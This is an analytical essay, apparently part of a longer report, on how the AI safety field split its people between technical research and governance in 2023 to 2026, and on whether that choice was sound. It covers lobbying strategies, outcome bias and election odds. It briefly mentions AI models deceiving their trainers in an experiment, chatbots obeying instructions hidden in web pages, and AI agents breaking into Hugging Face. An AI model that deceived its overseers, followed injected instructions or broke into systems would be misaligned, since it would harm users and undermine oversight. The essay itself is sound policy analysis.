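If Bowkis and colleagues are right, the most valuable people in 2026 are those who can judge whether a body of evidence supports a claim of safety. Learning to do this takes years. Someone who entered technical research in 2023 would by now have more experience than the average participant in Anthropic's comparison, which is probably the best reason to regret that people went elsewhere.

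### Do companies use the results?

A safety technique has no effect until a company uses it. Teichman found that research and production are separate jobs at the leading companies. Production staff have to make a model safer without making it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Companies mostly fill the production jobs with their own engineers, so an outsider can publish a good method and have no say in whether a company uses it.

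Companies will generally adopt a technique if ignoring it would hurt them more than using it. Technical research can make a technique less burdensome to use, while laws, lawsuits and public anger make it riskier to ignore. For some failures research is enough, because customers notice when a chatbot invents facts or obeys instructions hidden in a web page. Chan also credits OpenAI with serious efforts to keep its models' reasoning useful for monitoring, which no law requires.

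The effort needed to fix the failures in Anthropic's study may be falling quickly. Working on the early version of Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 took about 60 hours to find a method that closed 65 per cent of the gap with around 2,400 training examples. That is close to the 72 per cent Anthropic reached with its full alignment training, though the early version had already had some safety-related training, and the score covers only these ten failures. Anthropic has published the software for other developers to use, and a company would save little by skipping a fix that takes so little work.

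A company that holds back a model customers want mainly loses revenue and ground to competitors, and technical research can't do much to reduce those losses. Anthropic, for example, dropped its pledge to pause, and no new alignment technique would have made that pledge much easier to keep. For decisions like that, technical research looks insufficient without rules or political pressure.

Technical work has also changed policy, mostly by making a danger concrete. The British and American governments used tests that Open Philanthropy had paid for. Chan thinks people are much more reasonable about concrete concerns than about abstract arguments. He says demonstrations of risk in 2024 tended to be academic examples of jailbreaks, whereas by 2026 officials could look at Mythos. But extra safety research in 2023 could not have produced a demonstration this persuasive, because Mythos finds real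 security flaws and the models of that time were much too weak to do so. Its influence is therefore weak evidence that earlier demonstrations would have done more than lobbying.

### Research that governance paid for

In July 2025 UK AISI launched the Alignment Project with over £15 million for outside researchers, and by February 2026 the total had reached £27 million. According to the announcement, applicants came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Grants went to economists and mathematicians as well as computer scientists. One project applies the economics of incentives to controlling AI systems, and another tries to make the results of training more predictable.

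At recent exchange rates, £27 million is about $35 million, or some 70 per cent of what Open Philanthropy spent on technical safety projects in 2024. That made a government institute staffed partly through the governance bet one of the larger funders of alignment research. The average grant was about £450,000, so the three governance grants mentioned earlier, together worth over $14 million, would have paid for roughly two dozen projects of that size.

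Some of the money came from outside the government, and some might have gone to alignment research anyway. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and several philanthropic funds also contributed. UK AISI's smaller Challenge Fund asks applicants to propose research that would not otherwise happen, but outsiders can't easily check whether the funded research meets that standard.

It has not been a dependable source either. In February the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round. By August, AISI said on its website that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

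### How much difference the extra people would have made

Suppose again that 65 more people had gone into technical research. By McAleese's counts, the technical field grew by 70 to 100 people a year between 2022 and 2025, so it would have reached its 2025 size about eight to eleven months earlier, which matters if timelines are short. Those people would now be experienced researchers, whom organisations are short of. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* quotes figures from MATS showing that 80 per cent of the programme's pre-2025 alumni went on to work in AI safety and 10 per cent founded an organisation in the field. At that rate, 65 people would have founded six or seven. One more group with METR's skills would have been valuable after the break-in at Hugging Face.

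But the gain depends on there being enough good mentors in 2023. Without them, newcomers might have learned slowly or left. Most would have studied small or outdated models, often on problems that automated researchers can now work on for $4 an hour. Some would have joined Anthropic or OpenAI, which decide what safety research they use. The ambitious agendas had talented people and generous funding for years, and it is hard to see why another 65 people would have made one succeed.

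The evidence suggests that technical research lost fairly little, mainly the work of a few experienced researchers who moved into policy and of people who could have been trained earlier. Open Philanthropy's slowness to expand technical funding, which Berger has admitted, may therefore have mattered more than the number of people who chose governance. Faster grants between 2022 and 2024 could have paid for more mentors and training places, and the field had enough money to do this without giving up much of its policy work.

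## Whether a different political strategy would have done better

Technical research probably lost little when people chose governance. Critics can still argue that the field put about the right number of people into politics but gave them the wrong work. Several people have proposed alternatives, mostly after the reversal, when they knew what had failed. Some of these could have been tried in 2023, but others depend on conditions that did not exist then.

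### Researchers and advocates

Jason Green-Lowe directed the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small Washington group that lobbied Congress for strong AI safety laws. In 2025 he announced that CAIP could not get money from its usual donors and would have to close unless others funded it within 30 days. In a series of posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), he complained that the field had three governance researchers for every advocate and that this ratio was backwards.

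He counted job titles on organisations' websites, classing a "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "government relations associate" as an advocate. He left out government employees, technical researchers and his own ten staff, who he expected would soon need other jobs. He found 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in American AI governance, or 3.6 to one. He did not publish the underlying list because some groups prefer not to be known for AI safety, so outsiders can't easily check the count.

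Many policy researchers also talk to officials. Green-Lowe replied that if 200 researchers spent a tenth of their time on advocacy, and did it half as well as professionals, they would add the equivalent of ten advocates. The ratio of researchers to advocates would still be almost three to one.

His underlying point is that policy research has no effect until somebody takes it to a person with power. A large field should employ specialist researchers, but in a very small one the researchers should do advocacy themselves. As a rough model, suppose that results depend on the number of researchers multiplied by the number of advocates. Splitting the same 258 people evenly would then achieve nearly 50 per cent more. But this formula counts research only in the year it is done. Drafting work can stay useful for longer, as California's did in Illinois, so the best mix probably has more researchers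 than the formula suggests.

CAIP's own record offers modest support for advocacy. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* (2025), a post-mortem by a former employee, counts 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years, fewer than one for each of the 535 voting members of Congress. Three offices accepted CAIP's changes to bills they were drafting. The author admits that nobody really knows what difference the work made, and that CAIP hired too quickly and lost two founding members of its team.

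The same author guesses that direct lobbying gets about $20 million of the roughly $800 million the field spends each year, though the share could be from 1 to 15 per cent. Funders worried that clumsy lobbying would make AI safety partisan. American tax law also made lobbying harder to fund, because donors can't deduct gifts to groups that mainly lobby.

Green-Lowe seems to have been right about how few lawmakers the field had reached. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), the head of the French think tank CeSIA counted 40 members of Congress, about 7 per cent, who had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by July 2026. The post also gives a doubling time of five and a half months, but that can't have held for the whole period, since three members in early 2023 would then have become about 500. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September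 2026, a policy adviser quoted in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026) said that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. The adviser may have exaggerated, but the remark is embarrassing for a field that had spent three years on governance.

More advocates would probably not have won the licensing law CAIP wanted, because Republicans controlled the House in 2023 and 2024 and Congress did not pass even much weaker bills. The 2024 proposals to write the US AI Safety Institute into law had a better chance of passing. If a few dozen more lobbyists had helped pass one of them, Lutnick could not have remade the institute just by announcing the change.

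### Telling legislators about extinction

ControlAI, a campaign group based in Britain, thinks that advocates have been too timid about what they say. Gabriel Alfour, who came up with its plan for reaching lawmakers, argues in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026) that most politicians have never heard that AI might cause human extinction. He says think tanks act as if politicians had heard the argument and needed persuading, so they guard their respectability and talk about milder problems.

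ControlAI instead emails politicians, asks for a meeting and tells them about extinction and the case for binding rules. Alfour says experts warned him these subjects were outside the Overton window, the range of ideas politicians can discuss without looking ridiculous. In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 of them backed its campaign. A reader of *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* replied that he didn't know who these experts were or exactly what they had told Alfour. The experts were plainly wrong if they said lawmakers would refuse to listen, but they might still be right if they said lawmakers would listen and then do nothing.

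The 112 are a small minority of Parliament, and those who agree to a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than their colleagues. Signing a statement also carries little political risk, and Britain has not yet passed a law on advanced AI. Still, the campaign is good evidence that officials do not turn people away for raising the subject.

The head of CeSIA gives an example of the caution Alfour complains about. Around ten civil society groups wrote a joint submission to an international consultation that named no specific danger from AI, because an official who disagreed about one risk might dismiss everything else. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks and then declined to sign. Leaving out specific dangers was defensible in a single document, but if every group does it, officials may conclude that nobody is worried.

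Blunt advocacy was possible in 2023, when MIRI adopted it and found officials more receptive than it had expected. The best evidence of its effects came in September 2026, after Coxon's warning. Ted Cruz, who had led the push for a moratorium on state AI laws, said on *The View*, "This is scary stuff." The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction* (2026) reports that the Florida Republican Anna Paulina Luna called for a special session of Congress on AI. But Trump said he had no concerns about extinction. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, warned that emergency rules would make the US lose the race with China, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026).

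Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he spoke two months after AI agents broke into Hugging Face. A think tank analyst using the same words in 2024 would have had neither advantage. Plain warnings won politicians' attention quickly in 2023 and again in 2026, but by December 2026 Congress had passed no law on catastrophic risk. Bluntness seems to solve the problem of ignorance that Alfour describes, but not the shortage of votes.

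### Courting both parties

Anton Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, written soon after the Paris summit of February 2025, gives the most useful account of why the early successes did not last. In 2023 politicians knew they understood little about AI and wanted somebody to explain it. Experts who explained it, as some did for Rishi Sunak, could add their own warnings. This could work only once, because by 2025 politicians thought they understood AI, and their aides could look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047.

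Leicht thought AI safety was by then tied closely enough to Democrats for Republicans to punish it, but not closely enough for a Democratic victory to revive it. He was sceptical of attempts to "speak Republican" by renaming safety as security. Officials would notice that the same people were proposing the same policies, so advocates would also have to give something up. The experience of the government institutes suggests he was right, since both changed their priorities along with their names, which was a large loss for the field.

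Courting Republicans from the start would have been easier. CAIP did so, and endorsed Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican who had pledged to prioritise AI safety. Kean later questioned AI companies about their security promises in language close to CAIP's. In a second essay, late in 2025, Leicht suggested why more Republican allies would have helped. David Sacks could safely attack effective altruists because the Republican Party had none, but he would have offended powerful Republicans if he had dismissed worries about children or jobs in the same way.

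Some people in the field make a more serious but unproven charge, that Open Philanthropy avoided funding right-leaning groups. Its public grant register cannot settle the question because, as the CAIP post-mortem notes, funders do not publish every grant and some say they may leave out political advocacy. Open Philanthropy gave large grants to both the charitable and the lobbying arms of Americans for Responsible Innovation, but that shows only that it did not object to advocacy as such. Proving the charge would require comparing how it treated similar applications from left and right. If few conservatives worked on AI safety, it may have received few applications from them.

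By 2026 the field had Republican allies it had done little to recruit. Cruz was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic risks, and Josh Hawley was investigating OpenAI. None of these allies had changed Trump's mind. Courting Republicans earlier would probably have made Congress friendlier and given the federal institute more defenders, but it probably would not have stopped Trump from revoking Biden's order.

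### A mass movement

Another group of critics thinks the field should have appealed to the public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) presents the case through Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, and John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network. They would organise people around harms the public already feels, involving jobs, children, surveillance and data centres, and then introduce the risk of extinction. McCoy argues that AI safety can never match the industry's money unless it joins groups that can supply voters.

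AI safety's own protests have been small, which helps explain why the field wants help. In March 2026, a demonstration outside Anthropic's office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, every demographic group ranked extinction last among its worries about AI.

Leicht objects that a movement about everything would drop the concern that makes AI safety distinctive. November's local votes support him, because the successful measures restrict buildings, not AI models. McCoy could answer that the measures covered only buildings because AI safety groups had not joined the campaigns, but it is hard to see how a town could put a rule about model testing on its ballot.

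A movement is also hard to control. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat of PauseAI, a protest group. PauseAI condemned the attack. The Center for AI Safety had earlier hired Sherman to run its public engagement, then parted ways with him about two weeks later, after clips emerged of him saying that people should burn down the AI labs. He said he regretted the words.

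This strategy was only partly available in 2023. PauseAI and others could have organised then, but far fewer people had a data centre planned nearby or a child who confided in a chatbot. Most of the anger that McCoy wants to organise grew between 2024 and 2026, without much help from the field.

### A deal with the technology right

Leicht proposed nearly the opposite in late 2025. He backed Dean Ball's idea that safety advocates should make a deal with the "tech right", the investors and officials around Sacks who ran much of Trump's AI policy. Advocates would accept federal preemption of state AI laws in return for federal rules on the most advanced models.

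He argued to the technology right that its position was weaker than it looked. It brought Trump money and expertise but hardly any voters, so it did best on subjects that voters ignored, and voters were starting to notice AI. Fighting the safety movement would waste money that it needed for fighting populists in its own party. He told safety advocates that the populists who might replace Sacks's circle understood AI less well and would probably make worse policy. A Republican Party split over AI also gave outsiders more chances to influence the party.

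The midterms confirmed much of Leicht's warning to the technology right. They also make the deal look worse for the safety side, which would have given up state laws just before its bargaining position improved. Obernolte and Trahan's proposal for a three-year preemption was roughly the kind of deal he had in mind, and Trahan backed away from it after the Democrats won.

Nobody could have known this in late 2025, but there was already good reason for doubt. A lasting deal needed an act of Congress, and by Leicht's own account the technology right's influence lay outside Congress. The Senate had just voted 99 to 1 against the technology right's moratorium. Sacks and his allies could offer friendlier treatment from the White House, but the White House could withdraw that at any time.

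No such deal was available in 2023, because Biden was president and California, New York and Illinois had no laws on catastrophic risk to trade away.

### Working through the quiet years

Jess Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, took the lack of interest as her starting point. An adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, she made three proposals after the Paris summit:

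- Advocates should try to raise political interest with better arguments, aimed at officials or at the public.
- They should also look for policies that reduce AI risk and genuinely serve a goal that governments already have. Her examples were AI-assisted vaccine development, better government monitoring of AI, and preparation for crises such as large cyberattacks.
- They should prepare for the return of interest by writing rules that were not yet politically possible.

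The second proposal has the best record, because government testing of AI survived in Washington and London partly by serving goals such as national security. Whittlestone warned against promoting safety under false pretences. That warning matters because a government that funds testing out of fear of hackers gets tests of hacking, as the White House framework of 2026 shows.

Rob Wiblin's advice on 80,000 Hours in December 2026 is essentially an urgent version of her third proposal. Supporters of a strong law would need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override a veto, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and dozens in the House. Wiblin doubts that they can get those votes without another shock at least as large as the Hugging Face break-in. He says politicians might be 10 or 100 times more willing to act after such a shock, so people should draft excellent legislation now,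 while they have time to think.

He expects the politics to be unfamiliar. Legislators who know little about AI would join the debate, the public would want a simple message, and some people might support measures partly because they would harm AI companies. He guesses that the slogan will be "ban superintelligence". Until then, he thinks Congress could pass popular measures, such as requiring companies to protect their models from Chinese theft, and the Senate could block unsuitable nominees.

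When lawmakers returned in alarm in September 2026, the House had four working days left before the campaign and the senators' bipartisan bill had no published text, according to The Straits Times. In November ethanelasky listed one far-reaching federal bill, a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, and half a dozen more modest ones. He wanted an ambitious bill ready, on the scale of the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. That example should also worry advocates, because many of the law's supporters came to regret the surveillance powers it gave the government.

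CAIP prepared such a text in 2023. It drafted a licensing system with independent auditors and emergency powers, but closed a year before Congress became alarmed. The former employee who wrote its post-mortem called this one of the biggest losses, because no other advocacy group seemed to be working on a law of that kind. ethanelasky still lists CAIP's bill as one of three rival plans, alongside ControlAI's draft and a treaty from MIRI. An up-to-date bill would not have got past Johnson or Trump in September, but keeping a few lawyers working on one would have cost very little. This is probably the clearest case of the field neglecting a useful kind of governance work.

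People can also disagree about what a shock shows. Some in the field once expected that catching a model deceiving its trainers would halt AI development. When Anthropic published an experiment in which a model did this, experts spent the following days arguing about whether it counted.

### Thinking before acting

Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, doubts that the field understands politics well enough for any of this. In a 2024 talk in Boston, he divided its history into three periods. People first worked out what mattered, then founded organisations, and since about the time of ChatGPT have influenced events on a national scale. He argued that the habits that suited founding organisations now do harm. A start-up can gamble on a huge success because failure hurts only the company, but people who help write a country's rules can do enormous damage.

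He thought environmentalism had made climate change worse by opposing nuclear power, and he could imagine AI safety doing something similar. For example, badly designed rules might stop companies from adopting safety techniques, and limits on openly available models might hold back interpretability. He wanted people to study the forces that shape politics over decades, and he planned to offer prizes for honest accounts of the field's past mistakes. He had also said in a survey of AI safety experts that the field relied too much on fundraising and back-room deals, according to Transformer.

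This seems wise about the risks but less helpful about what to do. Officials were most receptive in 2023, and a field that had spent that year studying would have missed that opportunity. Ngo offered his own theory of politics with heavy disclaimers, and nobody can say when such thinking is good enough to act on. Green-Lowe would call it more research. But their complaints are similar, because Green-Lowe objects to studies that never deal with a real law, and Ngo wants more knowledge of how real politics works. Some of that knowledge was easy to get in 2023. Someone who had worked in two administrations could have quickly explained what a new president does to the previous one's orders.

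### What could be combined

| Strategy | Who proposed it | Open in 2023? | Hard to combine with |
|---|---|---|---|
| More advocates, fewer researchers | Green-Lowe, 2025 | Yes, and CAIP tried it | Ngo's pause for thought |
| Plain talk of extinction | Alfour, 2026 | Yes, and MIRI tried it | Quiet work on shared goals |
| Courting both parties | CAIP, then Leicht, 2025 | Yes | A movement against technology companies |
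| Mass movement on everyday harms | McCoy and Sherman, 2026 | Partly | A deal with the technology right |
| Deal on preemption | Ball and Leicht, 2025 | No | State laws, a mass movement |
| Policies that serve other goals | Whittlestone, 2025 | Yes | Plain talk of extinction |
| Laws drafted for a crisis | Whittlestone, 2025; Wiblin, 2026 | Yes | Little |
| Better political thinking first | Ngo, 2024 | Yes | Rapid action while officials are receptive |

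In hindsight, the best strategies available in 2023 would have moved a few dozen people from writing policy papers to meeting regularly with both parties in Congress, and had some of them keep an ambitious bill up to date. This would probably have produced a federal institute established by law and a few more Republican allies. Those gains would have been worth having, but they would not have kept Biden's order in force.

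Opponents rarely distinguish between AI safety organisations, which makes it hard for those organisations to pursue incompatible strategies at the same time. For example, ControlAI might frighten legislators while a think tank quietly helped officials test for cyberattacks. Sacks attacked a single "doomer industrial complex", and Leicht warned that critics would blame the whole movement for any unpopular state law that part of it had supported. A group that wanted to bargain with the White House would have had to answer for what every other group said.

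## Whether the decision was sound on what was known at the time

In hindsight, the field should have met more Republicans and written fewer papers. It is harder to settle whether its choices were bad at the time, because the people making them in 2023 and 2024 did not know who would win the next election. Anyone judging them today knows the result, and psychologists have found that knowing an outcome distorts people's judgement even when they think they should ignore it.

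### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result, even when the result is no evidence of how well the person decided. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, isolated it by telling people everything the decision maker knew, including the odds, and changing only the outcome.

In one experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One concerned a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop work. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His doctor chose to operate. Each student rated that choice twice, several cases apart, once after reading that the operation had succeeded and once after reading that it had killed him. The average rating was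 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death.

Students rated the successful version higher in 44 per cent of the matched pairs and the failed version higher in 9 per cent. They gave both versions the same rating in the rest, often because they remembered and repeated their earlier answer, so the design probably understated the bias.

Some students might have suspected that the doctor knew more than the description included. The third experiment, with 40 people, therefore used money and a fair roulette wheel. The table gives average ratings from the first three experiments. The second and third used a scale from −30 to 30.

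| Decision | Rating when the result favoured it | Rating when the result went against it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor chooses heart surgery (first experiment) | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient chooses heart surgery (first experiment) | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Doctor chooses liver surgery (second experiment) | 18.6 | 12.9 |
| Man gambles on an 80% chance of $300 instead of taking $200 | 7.5 | −6.5 |
| Man takes the $200 and learns how the gamble would have ended | 15.1 | 9.3 |

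The gamble was worth $240 on average, so it was a reasonable choice whether or not the man won. The last row matters most for the governance bet. The man received $200 either way, but people thought less of his choice when the gamble he had turned down would have paid off. Similarly, if interpretability researchers had found a way in 2025 to prove models safe, many more people would now call the move into governance foolish, although nobody in 2023 could have counted on that discovery.

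A larger replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023), found a stronger effect. Each of its 692 online participants saw only one version of the heart operation, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer. The gap between success and failure was about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 in the original. It was still 0.64 among participants who said that results should not count.

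Results can still be evidence of whether a decision was sound. Baron and Hershey point out that if we don't know what the decision maker knew, a bad result gives us some reason to suspect a bad decision. We can also learn the odds for future decisions from a run of results. Trump's election is weak evidence about the governance bet, because careful and careless planners would have faced it alike. How much of the field's work survived his inauguration is better evidence, because planners could choose whether to work on things that a new president could undo.

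### Three verdicts on one decision

Between late 2024 and late 2026 the bet looked like a success, then a failure, then a success again. Air Street Press' *Vibe shifts* (2024), published by a firm that invests in AI companies, argued that people worried about safety had got much of what they wanted. Britain had built a leading institute, and the top companies were submitting models for testing. In April 2026 *Have we already lost?* presented the same governance plans mostly as failures. In November, according to NDTV Profit, Brad Carson of Public First called the midterms "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

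The decisions made from 2022 to 2024 did not change between April and November. The political change in those months came mostly from the Democratic landslide, in which AI played only a small part. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, ranked AI perhaps fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash. Later events such as a war with Iran and high prices cannot have made a 2023 hiring decision any wiser.

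Baron and Hershey suspected that a result also draws attention to the arguments that fit it, so a death on the operating table makes the 8 per cent risk look larger. They found this effect for some of the medical decisions but not others. It seems a plausible description of the arguments over the bet. It was already true in 2023 that presidents can revoke executive orders and that voters like regulation, but people paid more attention to the first fact after January 2025 and to the second after November 2026.

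Chan's admission of naivety deserves more weight than an outsider's verdict, because he knows what he was thinking in 2024. But people's memories of their own expectations are unreliable. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how likely they would have thought that outcome beforehand. What people wrote at the time is therefore safer evidence.

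### What the election forecasts showed

Anybody planning in 2023 could have known that the White House had changed parties at five of the previous eight presidential elections. A plan that depended on the goodwill of the party in power had roughly even odds of losing it in January 2025.

Proper forecasts were available by the following summer. *Forecast predicts Donald Trump has a small but clear two-thirds lead* (The Economist, 12 June 2024) gave Biden a 34 per cent chance of winning. *Who is favored to win the 2024 presidential election?* (Morris, 2024), published by the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, had Trump winning 509 of 1,000 simulations and Biden 488. *The presidential election isn't a toss-up* (Silver, 2024) presented a model that disagreed with Morris's, and *Nate Silver's Election Forecast Bullish On Trump* (Burrowes, 2024) reported that Silver's model gave Trump a 66 per cent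 chance. Biden withdrew in July, and most forecasts for Trump against Kamala Harris were then close to even. A reasonable planner that summer should have put the probability of a Trump victory between a half and two-thirds.

A Trump victory did not necessarily mean a government hostile to AI safety. Trump had promised to cancel Biden's executive order on AI in December 2023, five weeks after it was signed, and the Republican platform repeated the pledge in July 2024. If he won, the order was therefore very likely to be cancelled. What would happen to the rest of AI policy was less clear, even after the vote. Dean Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional days after the election, thought Republicans were better placed than Democrats to take major AI risks seriously. He noted that Trump had voiced worries about AI in interviews, that Musk had surely explained the dangers to him, and that his daughter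 Ivanka had promoted a well-known essay series about the approach of very powerful AI. Harris, meanwhile, had applied the word "existential" to deepfakes and facial recognition.

These pieces can be put together as a rough probability. Suppose that in mid-2023 Trump had an even chance of winning, that a Trump government had an even chance of being hostile to AI safety, and that a Democratic one had a 10 per cent chance of losing interest. The chance of a hostile turn was then

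0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30

By July 2024, with Trump at 60 per cent and his party's pledge in print, one might have put the chance of hostility under him at 80 per cent:

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52

The 50, 80 and 10 per cent figures for how each government would behave are guesses. But it would have been hard to defend putting the risk of a political reversal below 25 per cent in 2023, or below 40 per cent a year later. People who joined the field's policy work in early 2023 had a better excuse for ignoring that risk than those who joined in the summer of 2024.

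### Policy windows and fading attention

Political scientists had also explained decades earlier why official interest of the kind AI attracted in 2023 seldom lasts. John Kingdon introduced the idea of a policy window in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which drew on some 250 interviews about American health and transport policy. Kingdon thought a window opens when three things that usually develop separately come together: officials notice a problem, specialists already have a workable proposal, and the political mood is favourable. Advocates who wait for the window to open before drafting their proposal are usually too late.

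Kingdon listed several reasons why policy windows close. Officials may feel they have dealt with the problem, or give up after failing to act. The event that alarmed them may pass from the news, and the people in key posts may leave. In 2023 a reader of the book could have applied at least two of these to AI. Biden's order let officials feel that they had responded, and the next likely change of personnel was on 20 January 2025.

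Anthony Downs, an economist, had described the public side of the same process in a 1972 essay about environmentalism. His "issue-attention cycle" has five stages:

1. Experts worry about a problem that the public ignores.
2. Some event alarms the public, which expects a quick solution.
3. People find out what a solution would cost, and who would have to give something up.
4. Many grow discouraged or bored, and attention falls.
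5. The problem drops into the background, but the agencies and programmes founded during the second stage mostly carry on.

At the end of 2024, Air Street Press described something very like Downs's third and fourth stages, without mentioning him. In 2023 Anthropic's Dario Amodei had warned Congress about biological weapons, and in 2024 he published a long essay on the good AI could do. Companies had seen from SB 1047 how the warnings might hurt them once legislators acted on them. Concern also cooled for better reasons, since models had not yet done most of the frightening things people had predicted. Air Street Press also thought the arguments of 2023 had left new institutions and research behind, as Downs would have expected.

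Downs's theory fits officials and companies better than the public, whose concern about AI barely moved between 2023 and 2025. Downs thought attention fades fastest when a problem hurts only a minority, and AI stopped fitting that description once data centres and hacking agents became national news. Still, the field could have learned from the theory that interest would probably fall, and that whatever it had turned into an institution by then had the best chance of lasting.

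### What the experts thought in 2024

AI safety experts did not all think the field had gone too far into policy. *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?*, published in May 2024, summarises interviews with 17 of them. Three thought the movement had historically underestimated its chances of winning over the public and getting policy passed. On this account, most people in AI safety had for years thought governance was a dead end, and had hoped to solve the technical problem themselves and have the first builders of very powerful AI adopt the solution.

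Three out of 17 is not many, but the interviewer asked an open question and did not ask the other 14 whether they agreed. The companion summary, *Big Picture AI Safety*, is more informative about what the experts wanted next. When asked how to prevent disaster, they focused on technical solutions, a culture of safety among AI researchers, sensible regulation and basic science. The research that excited them most was mechanistic interpretability, testing models from the outside, and governance research. They wanted a mixture of approaches, and if testing models counts as governance, two of their three favourites were part of what critics now call the mistake.

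A commenter on the interviews defended the older focus on technical work. The commenter thought early AI safety researchers were so bad at politics that they would have failed, and might have caused several more disasters like the Puerto Rico conference that preceded the founding of OpenAI. People with political skill arrived later, and perhaps that was the right time to start. This is a good argument about 2015, and it also suggests that in 2023 the field was better equipped for policy than it had ever been.

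Three of the experts interviewed also complained that the AI safety community was too cosy with the leading companies. Anthropic's weakened promises and the attacks on METR's independence two years later support that complaint, which was more about how the field pursued governance than how much of its effort went there.

### An illustrative calculation

The calculation below is an illustrative estimate of how much a one-in-two chance of a hostile government should have changed the division of effort. Its inputs are guesses, so only the reasoning should carry over.

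Let the technical share of the field be t and the governance share g, which add up to 1. Suppose the total value of the field's work is

ln(t) + v × ln(g)

The logarithm, written ln, makes returns diminish. Doubling either side's staff always adds the same amount, so the five-hundredth person adds less than the fiftieth. That seems realistic for technical research, given the shortage of experienced mentors in those years. The number v is the expected value of governance work compared with technical research. If the two are equally valuable under a friendly government, then

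v = (1 − p) + p × d

where p and d are again the chance of a hostile turn and the durable share.

Moving a small amount of effort from technical research to governance loses value at the rate 1/t and gains it at the rate v/g. The split is best when the two rates are equal, which gives

g = v / (1 + v)

A planner who ignored the risk would set v to 1 and put half the field into governance. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, v is 0.6 and the best share for governance is 37.5 per cent. In a field of 1,100 people, roughly its size in 2025, the difference is about 138 people who would do technical research instead of governance.

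The mistake lowers the score only slightly. With v at 0.6, an even split scores −1.109 and the best split scores −1.059. Shrinking the whole field by 3 per cent while keeping the best split would lower the score by the same 0.05, so having 138 people in the wrong place does about as much harm as losing 34 people altogether. This is because the last people on each side are almost equally useful near the best split, so moving some of them to the other side changes the score little.

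| Assumptions | v | Best governance share | People out of 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of a hostile turn | 1.00 | 50% | 550 |
| p = 0.5, d = 0.6 | 0.80 | 44% | 489 |
| p = 0.3, d = 0.2 (the guess for mid-2023) | 0.76 | 43% | 475 |
| p = 0.5, d = 0.2 | 0.60 | 37.5% | 413 |
| The same, with a backlash cost of 0.3 | 0.45 | 31% | 341 |
| Certain hostile turn, d = 0.2 | 0.20 | 17% | 183 |

The fifth row allows for advocacy that makes a hostile government worse. If c is the harm from that backlash, then v = (1 − p) + p × (d − c). With c at 0.3 and d at 0.2, governance work does net harm after a hostile turn, but a planner should still have put almost a third of the field into it because there was an even chance that the turn wouldn't happen. Whether d is nearer 0.2 or 0.6 depends partly on how one counts the surviving institutes and state laws.

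Governance made up 45 per cent of the field in 2025, according to Stephen McAleese's headline figures. Compared with the best split for p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, that share wastes the equivalent of about 1 per cent of the field's effort, or about 4 per cent if the backlash is counted. Someone who knows that the hostile turn happened will compare it with the last row instead and find a waste of about 16 per cent, or one person in six. Hindsight roughly accounts for the difference between 1 and 16 per cent.

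A person who thinks governance work under a friendly government is worth twice as much as technical research, as in the example at the start, should double v from 0.6 to 1.2. The best share then rises from 37.5 to 55 per cent, a bigger change than the risk of reversal caused. Arguments about whether the bet was sound are therefore mostly about how useful policy work is when officials are listening, and Trump's election did little to settle that.

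### Where the calculation breaks down

The reassuring result depends heavily on diminishing returns. If every extra person adds as much value as the last, the total is t + v × g, and the best plan puts everybody on whichever side is more valuable. With v at 0.6, all 1,100 people belong in technical research, and an even split produces 20 per cent less value. With v at 1.2, they all belong in governance. No sensible person recommends either plan, which suggests that most people do believe in diminishing returns.

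Politics may also have thresholds. A bill usually needs 60 votes to advance in the Senate, so a half-sized lobbying effort might achieve nothing while a full-sized one gets a law passed. In that case a compromise could be worse than either extreme. This is a stronger objection to having spread people thinly over think tanks, summits and company policies.

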